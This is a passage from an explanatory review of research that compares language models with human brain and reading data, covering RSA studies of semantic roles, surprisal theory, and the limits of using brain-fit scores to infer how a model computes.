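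The readers always saw the intact text, so the experiment shows which part of the model's hidden states the regression uses. It doesn't show that word order matters little to the brain. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 XL may partly reconstruct the original sentence from the scrambled words, that fMRI may be too slow to pick up the effects of structure, and that the result might differ for sentences like "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only word order shows who introduced whom to whom.

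Another problem is that they used shuffled splits, which can put one sentence in the training data and its neighbour in the test data. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic, and scrambling a sentence's words leaves its topic intact, so this leakage would make word order look less important than it is. The results show signs of leakage. Kauf and colleagues got an unexpectedly high score when they fitted and tested the regression on random words, with the preceding random words as context, and they suspected that the context interacted with the data split. Still, the results that Feghhi and colleagues obtained with whole passages held out support the same conclusion about word order.

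Sentence structure may explain somewhat more of the brain response when recordings are longer. In the conference poster *Decomposing the neural correlates of language*, Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed fMRI from three people who each listened to about twenty hours of stories. They attribute about 60% of the explained variance to words and word senses, 30% to syntax and semantic roles, and 10% to the broader story. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) split a model's hidden states into features and sorted these into categories. Semantic features alone accounted for 52% of the explained variance, syntactic features for 12% and lexical features for none. The two breakdowns are hard to compare because Fodor and Wehbe group word senses with words, whereas the other study separates semantic from lexical features.

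### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

A better test uses sentences in which words and structure vary separately. It also helps to use a method that doesn't fit thousands of weights, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether pairs of sentences that produce similar brain activity also produce similar activity in the model.

The researcher first represents each sentence *i* by its pattern of activity across voxels, **b**ᵢ, and by the model's vector for it, **m**ᵢ. Every pair of sentences then gets two similarities:

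brain similarity(*i*, *j*) = cosine of the angle between **b**ᵢ and **b**ⱼ

model similarity(*i*, *j*) = cosine of the angle between **m**ᵢ and **m**ⱼ

The RSA score is the correlation between these two lists across all pairs. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from most to least similar. The brain and model vectors can have different lengths, and the model doesn't need vectors as long as it gives a similarity for each pair.

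However, RSA fits no weights, so every number in the model's vector counts towards the similarity. It therefore tests how the model organises sentences overall, whereas an encoding model can rely on a few useful directions and ignore the rest.

### Thirty readers and 108 sentences

In *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki used RSA with sentences they had written for the study. From each of six base sentences, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", they made a group of 18 related sentences. Some versions added details such as a time or place, which changed the words but kept the main event. Others replaced the subject, verb or object. In the crucial "swapped" versions, the same nouns exchanged roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

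The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. The 918 pairs within a group (153 in each of the six groups) are the most important, because those sentences share much of their vocabulary.

Thirty people read every sentence in a 7-tesla scanner, in most cases four times, and answered occasional questions about the meaning. Each person saw the sentences in a different random order, so drowsiness or scanner drift could not consistently make the same pairs look alike. The researchers kept only voxels that responded fairly consistently when a sentence was repeated, and controlled for differences in sentence length.

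They focused on four kinds of model:

- The word average takes the mean of fixed vectors for the content words and ignores their order.
- The transformer result is the mean of the scores of five models, including an OpenAI embedding model.
- The graph model represents a sentence as a network of concepts and relations, and counts how many connections two sentences share.
- The role model uses GPT-4 to sort the words into eight roles, such as agent, patient and location, and then compares two sentences role by role.

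The role model's similarity is a weighted average:

similarity = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*s*ᵣ / Σᵣ *w*ᵣ

Here *s*ᵣ measures how similar the words in role *r* are, and it is zero if only one of the sentences has that role. The weight *w*ᵣ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants, and 0.5 for details such as time and place. The researchers took the weights from an earlier study rather than tuning them to the brain data. For a swapped pair, the model compares "cameraman" with "director" because both are agents, and the similarity falls.

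The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs. The brain column is for the language network, averaged over readers, and the other column is for similarity ratings from 486 other people.

| Model | Correlation with brain | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.698 |

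The role model matched the brain significantly better than the transformers did, and the transformers matched it significantly better than the word average did. Fodor and colleagues had predicted this order before collecting the data. They made no prediction for the graph model, which did not differ significantly from the role model.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain data, and the word average and the transformers did almost equally well. In most pairs, the two sentences are about different topics, so any model that represents words can tell them apart.

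### Reading a negative correlation

A negative RSA score means that the pairs a model treats as most similar tend to be the ones whose brain patterns are least similar. A model unrelated to the brain would score about zero. This example uses made-up similarities between the cameraman sentence and three variants:

| Variant | Word average | Role model | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place added | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
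| Verb replaced | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Roles swapped | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The word average ranks the pairs in exactly the opposite order from the brain, which gives a rank correlation of −1, while the role model's correlation is +1. The word average gives the swapped sentence a similarity of 1.00 because it has the same content words. The tendency is much weaker in the real data, but Fodor and colleagues interpret it the same way, as evidence that brain patterns are highly sensitive to structure. The transformers fall between the extremes because they rate swapped pairs as less similar than the word average does, but still too similar.

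The ratings make this interpretation less secure. If brain similarity followed meaning as people judge it, the word average should correlate positively with the brain, as it does with the ratings (0.437). The ratings should also correlate strongly with the brain, but their correlation was close to zero and lower than the role model's. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly (0.954).

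Fodor and colleagues call this low correlation surprising. They point out that the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time, and that seeing many similar pairs may have influenced the ratings. The instructions also asked raters to consider both the individual words and the overall idea, which would raise the similarity ratings of pairs with shared words. These explanations are plausible, but the study has no independent confirmation that its measure of brain similarity reflects sentence meaning.

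The effects are also small. The role model's rank correlation of 0.070 corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation in ranks, and the word average's correlation of −0.204 corresponds to about 4%. Reversing the word average's ranking would therefore predict brain similarity on these pairs better than the role model does. Something that varies inversely with word overlap clearly matters in these data, but semantic roles, at least as this model measures them, explain little of it.

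Sentence length is one possible explanation. Fodor and colleagues found that any two long sentences evoked similar brain patterns, whatever they meant. Long sentences also tend to contain extra details, so they have less word overlap with other sentences and more roles in common with one another. The main results were similar when they controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

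### Points from the reviewers

The journal published its reviewers' comments with *When word order matters*. One reviewer worried that the sentences' appearance on the screen might explain some of the results, because the match with the structural models was clearest in the visual cortex. In reply, Fodor and colleagues controlled for the similarity of responses in the visual cortex. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, and the transformers' scores fell more than those of the role and graph models. The reviewer still noted that the match with the structural models weakened in other brain areas.

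The same reviewer pointed out that a transformer had the best score across all the sentence pairs. That score came from one of the earliest layers of Llama 3, where similarity largely reflects sentence length and appearance. The transformer's advantage disappeared with the visual control.

The same graphs also correlated positively or negatively with brain activity depending on how the researchers measured similarity. A second role-based model, which extracted roles more crudely, matched brain activity poorly. The result therefore supports one particular role-based model, with one similarity measure, more strongly than it supports the general idea that explicit roles make a model more like the brain.

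Another reviewer would have preferred minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues wanted more natural variation, but this variation makes it harder to know which difference between two sentences changed the brain response. All 108 sentences are also single active clauses, so the results may not hold for other kinds of sentence.

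### Role information in attention heads

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) came much closer to minimal pairs, although they compared models with human ratings and not with brain data. They started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and made two main variants of each:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event with a different structure.
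- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same structure but reverses the roles.

For BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and a similarly sized model called Persimmon, the sentence with reversed roles was more similar to the original than the passive sentence about the same event was. The opposite was true for people. Denning and colleagues attribute the models' result to syntax. Word overlap may also contribute, since the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

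A similarity computed from the whole hidden state could miss role information held in a small part of it. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same or reversed roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences with twelve structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and tested the classifiers on structures left out of the training. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

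Classifiers using hidden states mostly scored below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures were left out. The researchers then tried BERT's attention weights. Several of its 144 heads did well, and the best reached 0.79. In that head, the verb's attention weight was higher for the agent than for the patient in most of the structures, whichever was the grammatical subject. For comparison, about 70% of people gave higher similarity ratings to pairs with the same roles.

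The hidden-state result is weaker evidence of missing information than it seems. The classifier received the difference between two sentences' hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. The difference is 0 for a pair with the same roles and +2 or −2 for a pair with reversed roles. A linear classifier has only one cut-off on this scale, so it can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2. If +2 and −2 were equally common, it would get at most 75% right, even though the original number identifies the agent perfectly.

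The comparison with attention heads isn't quite even either. For the heads, the researchers located the verb and nouns and gave the classifier only the ten attention weights between them. For the hidden states, the classifier had to identify the roles from the full vector of a single token.

### Containing, using and organising

These studies bear on three different claims about a model: that it contains information about roles, that it uses this information, and that it organises sentences by role as brains do.

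| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains role information | A classifier can recover the roles from its internal activity | Good for attention heads in BERT, mixed for hidden states |
| The model uses it | Reversing the roles changes the output, or removing the information harms it | Good for the output of GPT-4, little for particular components |
| The model organises sentences by role as brains do | Sentences with the same roles are similar in both | Mostly negative, from one small set of sentences |

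Information can be present without having much influence on overall similarity. Suppose a vector has 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, where the first 99 describe the words and the last indicates the agent. Two sentences with the same words and reversed roles differ only in the last number, so their cosine similarity is (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. They would look nearly identical in an RSA, even though the last number is enough to determine who did what.

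Ordinary text can mislead tests of the first claim, because a classifier may learn that people tend to be agents and objects tend to be patients. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order* (2022) therefore trained classifiers on standard sentences and tested them on sentences where word order decides the role. (The full title adds "except when it matters".)

The strongest evidence for the second claim comes from GPT-4's answers. When Fodor and colleagues asked it to rate how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the 918 pairs, higher than any other model's. It could hardly do that without taking roles into account. The role model, which matched the brain best among the main models, also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles, so its role information came from a transformer. None of this shows where in GPT-4 the information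 is, and Denning and colleagues leave to future work whether the attention heads they found influence a model's predictions.

Only the third claim concerns brains, and Fodor and colleagues limit their conclusion to that claim. They state that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

### What surprisal can say about meaning

Surprisal doesn't identify the meaning of a word or a sentence. "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" describe different events but could have the same total surprisal. Rewriting an active sentence in the passive can change its surprisal quite a lot, even though it still describes the same event.

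With well-chosen sentences, surprisal can still show whether a model's predictions depend on meaning. For example, the same words come before "chopped" in "The cook forgot which onion the chef had chopped" and "The cook forgot which chef the onion had chopped", so a model that ignored word order would give "chopped" the same surprisal in both. If its surprisal is, say, 4 bits in the first sentence and 9 in the second, the order of the nouns must have affected the prediction.

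Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tested language models with experiments of this kind from research on human readers. The models distinguished plausible from implausible verbs by who was doing what to whom, but none reproduced the human pattern of sensitivity to some role differences and not others.

A difference in surprisal is therefore evidence that a model uses role information when it predicts a word, but it can't show how the model represents the event. A closer match to human responses also doesn't always mean that a model handles meaning better, because the N400 hardly responds to some role reversals.

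## What a good fit implies about the computation inside a model

Surprisal depends only on the probabilities a model produces, so its limits as evidence about semantic roles apply to every other kind of structure too. These limits follow from the main argument for surprisal theory.

### How the structures cancel out

Levy starts with a reader who assigns a probability to every complete structure the sentence could have. A structure is all the words of the finished sentence plus an analysis of how they fit together. Each new word rules out the structures that have a different word in that place, and the reader scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one again.

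Suppose a reader has read "The girl saw the boy with a", and only four structures are possible. The probabilities are made up.

| Next word and analysis | Before the word | After "telescope" |
|---|---|---|
| "telescope", which the girl looks through | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| "telescope", which the boy is holding | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "dog", which is with the boy | 0.45 | 0 |
| "hat", which the boy is wearing | 0.30 | 0 |

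The two surviving structures had a total probability of 0.25, so the reader has to multiply both by four. In general, every structure *T* that survives the word *w* grows by the same factor:

P(*T* | context, *w*) / P(*T* | context) = 1 / P(*w* | context)

Levy measures the size of the whole change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of this ratio for each structure and averages the results, weighted by the new probabilities:

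size of update = Σ P(*T* | context, *w*) × log₂ [P(*T* | context, *w*) / P(*T* | context)]

Since the ratio is the same for every surviving structure, it can move outside the sum. The probabilities left inside add up to one, which leaves:

size of update = log₂ [1 / P(*w* | context)] = surprisal(*w*)

For "telescope", the sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 bits, which equals −log₂ 0.25. The result would be the same whether the 0.25 belonged to one structure or a thousand. It also doesn't matter that the word leaves the odds between the analyses unchanged at three to two. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) states the same result, with the same formula, for possible meanings instead of grammatical analyses.

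The derivation assumes that the reader keeps every possible structure in mind. Levy accepts that the equality no longer holds exactly if the reader keeps only some of them, though it should still hold approximately if the most likely few account for most of the probability.

The derivation also gives the size of a change in probabilities, but not the work needed to make it. A reviewer of Levy's paper pointed out that a large change to a set of probabilities need not take more effort than a small one. Levy replied that the brain plausibly represents probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes should take more effort. Vigly, in *The Cost of Information*, objects that no known processing algorithm requires work directly proportional to surprisal. For example, a reader could draw structures at random, according to their probabilities, until one fits the new word. That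 takes four draws on average for a word with a probability of 1/4 and eight for one with a probability of 1/8, so each extra bit of surprisal doubles the average work.

### Two models with the same surprisals

It is easy to build two models that agree on every probability and have little else in common. Take a language with only four sentences:

| Sentence | Share of all text |
|---|---|
| "The key near the cup is lost" | 3/8 |
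| "The key near the cups is lost" | 3/8 |
| "The keys near the cup are lost" | 1/8 |
| "The keys near the cups are lost" | 1/8 |

The list model stores eight sentences, with three copies of each of the first two and one copy of each of the others. After every word, it crosses out the copies that don't match the words so far and counts how often each possible next word appears in the remaining copies.

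The rule model stores no sentences. It has a switch, which it sets to singular with a probability of 3/4 and to plural with a probability of 1/4. The switch decides between "key" and "keys" and later between "is" and "are", while the model chooses "cup" or "cups" with equal probability. When it reads a sentence, it sets the switch to match the subject. This is how the two models process "The keys near the cup are lost":

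| Word | List model | Rule model | Surprisal in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | 2 of 8 copies continue this way | The switch is on plural 1/4 of the time | 2 bits |
| "cup" | 1 of the 2 remaining copies | One of two equally likely nouns | 1 bit |
| "are" | The only remaining copy | Certain, because the switch is on plural | 0 bits |

The two models agree on every word of all four sentences, so reading times for these sentences could not favour one over the other. But only the rule model has a part that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural.

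Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Levy gives the example of a grammar that separates noun phrases for living things from those for non-living things. If both kinds are as common after verbs as elsewhere, the division does not change any word's probability.

Looking at hidden states doesn't necessarily help distinguish the two models. Suppose a voxel responds at the verb whenever the subject was plural. A regression can predict this response from the rule model's switch. The list model's internal state can be written as four numbers, one per sentence, each 1 if its sentence is still possible and 0 if not. A regression with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 turns these into 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The two models therefore get identical brain scores, although the list model has no separate representation of grammatical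 number.

The models make different predictions for a new sentence. After "The keys near the hat", the rule model can still predict "are", but the list model has no matching sentences to count. Damage also affects them differently. If the rule model's switch is stuck in one position, agreement fails in half of the possible sentences, whereas deleting one line from the list affects only that sentence and the predictions that counted it.

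### A strength or a gap

Researchers disagree about whether a theory should be neutral about structure. Futrell, Gibson and Levy call this neutrality a theoretical advantage in *Lossy-Context Surprisal* (2020). The hidden structures could be parse trees, representations of meaning, records of who has been mentioned, or vectors, and the predicted difficulty would still depend only on the word and its context. A psycholinguist can therefore test the theory without settling which grammar is right. Levy adds that the grammars used to estimate surprisal may have thousands of parameters, but the link to reading times has just one, the difficulty caused by each bit of surprisal.

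Neutrality is also a reason not to draw conclusions hastily. One study found that reading times in newspaper text follow the probability of each word given the word before it. This does not show that readers keep track of word pairs, because, as Levy points out, any richer process whose predictions are sensitive to the previous word would produce much the same correlation.

This neutrality has limits even within the theory. Futrell and colleagues propose that readers predict from an imperfect memory of the context, and accept that their version is less neutral because its predictions depend on what the reader remembers. In the toy language, suppose both models lose the information about the subject in "The keys near the cups". The list model then uses every sentence containing "near the cups" and gives "are" a probability of 1/4. If the rule model's switch has wrongly changed to singular,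 it gives "are" a probability of 0.

Another limit appears when the structure doesn't fully determine the word. Vigly's example is a typing error in "I love the quaint English langauge". Suppose that a reader gives the meaning "language" a probability of 1/4 beforehand, and that a writer who means "language" has a 1/8 chance of typing it this way. If no other meaning is plausible, then:

surprisal of "langauge" = −log₂(1/4 × 1/8) = 5 bits

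change in beliefs about meaning = log₂(1 / (1/4)) = 2 bits

The other 3 bits of surprisal come from the spelling. In a self-paced reading experiment, Vigly put expected and unexpected words into the same contexts, with and without typing errors. About twenty language models assigned high surprisal to the misspelled words whether or not the intended word was expected. But a misspelled expected word slowed people much less than a misspelled unexpected one. To explain this result, a theory has to specify what readers are trying to infer, which standard surprisal theory doesn't do.

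Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a language model because it fits best has also picked a particular algorithm, usually without knowing what it is. They see this as a problem for researchers who defend surprisal as a computational-level theory, as many do. The term comes from the vision scientist David Marr and means an account of what a system computes and why, rather than how. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared GPT-2 and Pythia with RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. All three models' final predictions correlated with people's cloze responses, RoBERTa's somewhat less strongly. They then used the logit lens, which extracts a prediction from an inner layer, to see how each model arrived at its final prediction.

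The researchers gave the models 2,398 sentence openings from the Provo corpus and counted how many of each layer's ten most likely tokens were real words.

| Model | Real words among the top guesses, from first layer to last |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Very few at first, then a rapid rise that levels off around layer 10 of 13 |
| RoBERTa | Many at first, few in the middle layers, many again at the end |
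| GPT-2 | Fairly many throughout, with a dip just before the last layer |

One opening described Easter Island's isolated ecosystem as "suffering from the effects of". An early layer of Pythia predicted strings of brackets and dollar signs. A late layer of GPT-2 still predicted very common words such as "the" and "a", while RoBERTa's last layer predicted "deforestation" and "erosion".

Some of this contrast comes from the method. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores for tokens, so their early hidden states still decode into words. Pythia has a separate matrix for each step, and its early layers may look like nonsense only because the lens applies the wrong one. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues mention this difference. They don't compare two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points, which would show how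 much variation to expect when the design is identical. The results make it likely that the models reach their predictions in different ways, but don't show what those ways are.

In May 2025, the curators of the Natural Stories corpus, which more than 120 papers cite, announced that the original release had attached the self-paced reading times to the wrong words, one position off. Surprisal had predicted those times well for years. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what such a fit can reveal about the effort of processing a word if the fit still holds when the times are moved to a neighbouring word. Spillover probably explains part of this, since most regressions include the surprisal of earlier words, which can absorb the shift. Studies that used the original release still need rechecking, but the eye-tracking results and the brain recordings don't depend on it.

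Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, use a simulation to illustrate why surprisal predicts human data so well and why relying on it alone can hinder theories of how people combine words into phrases and sentences. Anything that makes some words more likely than others, including phrase structure, influences surprisal. Surprisal should therefore fit the data well even if the brain builds phrases without computing word probabilities.

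Buxó-Lugo and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance which models they consider cognitively plausible and which aspect of a model matters for their question. They ask reviewers not to routinely demand surprisal from the latest language model. They also object to Oh and Linzen's proposal to limit language models' memory so that the models fit human data better, which they see as chasing predictive power. That objection seems unfair, because the proposal is a testable hypothesis about how human memory works, which is the kind of hypothesis they want.

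A regression on word probabilities can't distinguish between models that compute the same probabilities in different ways. This is harmless, and even useful, when the question is whether predictable words are easier to read. GPT-2 and Pythia produce such similar final probabilities that the regression will usually give much the same answer with either. But it is a strong objection to using the same regression to argue that the brain works like a transformer.

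### From predicting the brain to working like it

That argument usually has this form: a model that works like the brain would predict brain activity, this model predicts brain activity, and therefore it works like the brain. This is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a street can also be wet because somebody washed it. Guest and Martin examine such inferences in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) by restating published claims about networks and brains in formal logic.

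Scientists rarely prove anything by deduction, though, and a good fit can still count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how often models that work differently from the brain would fit equally well. Suppose a researcher thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that a model works like the brain, and that such a model would pass a certain test 90% of the time:

| Chance that a differently working model passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
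|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |

If most models pass a test of fit to brain activity, passing it reveals little about the computation inside any one of them. Much of the evidence on brain scores suggests that the usual tests are this easy. Networks with random weights often reach a large part of the trained networks' score, and vectors from a model that translates English into German predict brain activity in people who speak no German.

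In the table, a failure lowers the researcher's belief from 10% to 3% even on the easy test. This is the best reason to compare fits, because they can rule models out even when they can't establish that one is right. For example, surprisal from hundreds of model variants failed to predict how often and how long people reread garden-path sentences, so none of those variants' probabilities, at the usual rates, can be the whole explanation.

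When a model fails to fit the data, the fault may lie in the model, the regression that connects it to the data, or the assumptions behind the regression. GPT-2's surprisal badly underestimated garden-path effects, yet Yoshida and colleagues trained the same architecture to account for most of them in self-paced reading. The original failure therefore ruled out GPT-2's original probabilities combined with a regression slope from ordinary text, but not transformers or surprisal theory in general.

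### When the right model loses

Ruling models out by comparison works only if the right model usually fits best when it is among the candidates. Researchers can't check this with real brains because nobody knows the right model, but they can simulate data from a chosen model and see whether the usual analysis identifies it.

Avitan and Golan (2025) did this for vision in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used 4.7 million choices by people who saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. They fitted a matrix of weights to each of 20 image-processing neural networks so that the network's measure of similarity predicted these choices as well as possible. This fitting plays the same part as the regression in an encoding model.

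Avitan and Golan then treated each network in turn as the true model, using its predictions to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as human answers have. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices about new images.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the true model came out best |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Less than 20% |
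| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the result supports the idea that fits can narrow down the candidates. But even with millions of choices, the analysis identified the wrong network more than one time in five. The mistakes were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often ranked first on data that another network had generated, and four of the 20 ranked below second place on average on their own data.

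The broader question of how the true network had been trained was not much easier to answer. With an enlarged set of 30 networks, the analysis identified the type of training (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text) only 73.7% of the time. Giving every network the same number of features did not solve the problem. A better explanation is that fitting moves the networks towards the human data and so towards each other. Networks that changed a great deal during fitting were harder to recognise afterwards.

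Without fitted weights, the true network was easier to identify, but the networks predicted people's choices much less accurately. Researchers who always choose the highest-scoring analysis will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling models apart.

These percentages don't carry over to brain recordings of language. Avitan and Golan say that the severity of the problem for neural data can't be inferred from their results, because brain recordings consist of many continuous signals instead of single choices. Their simulations also made the task easier by always including the true model among the candidates, which is almost certainly not the case when language models are compared with people. The same procedure would work for encoding models of language if researchers could simulate realistic brain noise, and it would make any study that ranks models by brain score more convincing.

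### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Comparing existing models also leaves the cause of a good fit unclear, because the models differ in many ways. Merlin and Toneva instead changed how well models fit the brain recordings and measured what else changed. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They also used two sets of fMRI recordings, one from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* word by word and one from six people reading stories from a radio programme.

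A small extra network attached to each model learned to predict the brain images from the model's last layer. Training improved this network's predictions while adjusting the language model to make those predictions harder. Ordinary training on the same text kept the language model good at predicting words. The control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real match between text and brain for the training to remove.

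The researchers kept only the pairs in which the altered model predicted brain activity significantly worse than its control but did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, this left pairs for six of the eight participants. They then tested both models in each pair on a large benchmark that covers grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and the structure of longer texts.

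The altered versions of BERT and Llama showed a clear overall loss, and the altered GPT-2 showed a weaker one. GPT-2's difference just missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055), and on the radio stories the procedure hardly reduced the model's fit to brain activity. The losses looked largest for grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant loss when averaged over all the models and recordings.

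Merlin and Toneva also trained models in the opposite direction, to improve the fit. These models outperformed the controls in every setting. They also outperformed the original models, which had none of this training, in most settings, but did worse in some. Part of their lead over the controls may therefore exist because training on shuffled images makes the controls worse.

This is better evidence than a correlation across models, because the researchers manipulated the fit and used a sensible control. They conclude that a model needs its match with the brain to be linguistically competent. This is hard to accept as stated, because the benchmark tests whether a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors can recover properties such as a word's part of speech. The altered models therefore lost information that a classifier could read out, but they did not get measurably worse at predicting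 words, at least on text from the same sources. In the toy language, scrambling the list model's four numbers could prevent a classifier from recovering whether the subject is singular or plural, even if a later step unscrambled them and predicted the verb perfectly.

The training also removes any information that helps predict the recordings, which may include confounds such as word position. The experiment shows that some of the information that predicts the recordings is also useful for linguistic tasks, but it can't show that the model uses this information the way the brain does.

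### Evidence that would reach the internals

A more informative intervention tests a specific claim about the computation against a rival that makes different predictions. To show that a model tracks grammatical number with something like the rule model's switch, a researcher would have to find the candidate component and flip it without changing the words. The model should then predict "is" after "The keys near the cups", and the flip should have the same effect with nouns and phrases that weren't used to find the component. The model's other predictions should stay roughly the same, and equally large changes to randomly chosen components should not have this effect. A model that relied on a list of memorised sentences would fail this test, even if a classifier could accurately read number from it.

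Most of the work on brain alignment stops before this stage, and so did Denning and colleagues' search for role information in attention heads.

Even a complete account of how a language model works would not show how the brain works. Researchers can rarely change one specific representation in a healthy person's brain, so they have to test more detailed predictions about human reading instead of relying on an average fit. For example, Vigly studied guessing algorithms, in which readers draw possible interpretations at random until one fits. If people read this way, reading times should rise more and more steeply with surprisal and also become more variable. Vigly found both patterns in the Natural Stories reading times, more clearly with better language models. The evidence is tentative because slow responses tend to be more variable for many other reasons, and the analysis first appeared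 before the curators corrected the corpus. But the predictions come from a particular algorithm, and a different algorithm that produced the same word probabilities could fail to predict these patterns.
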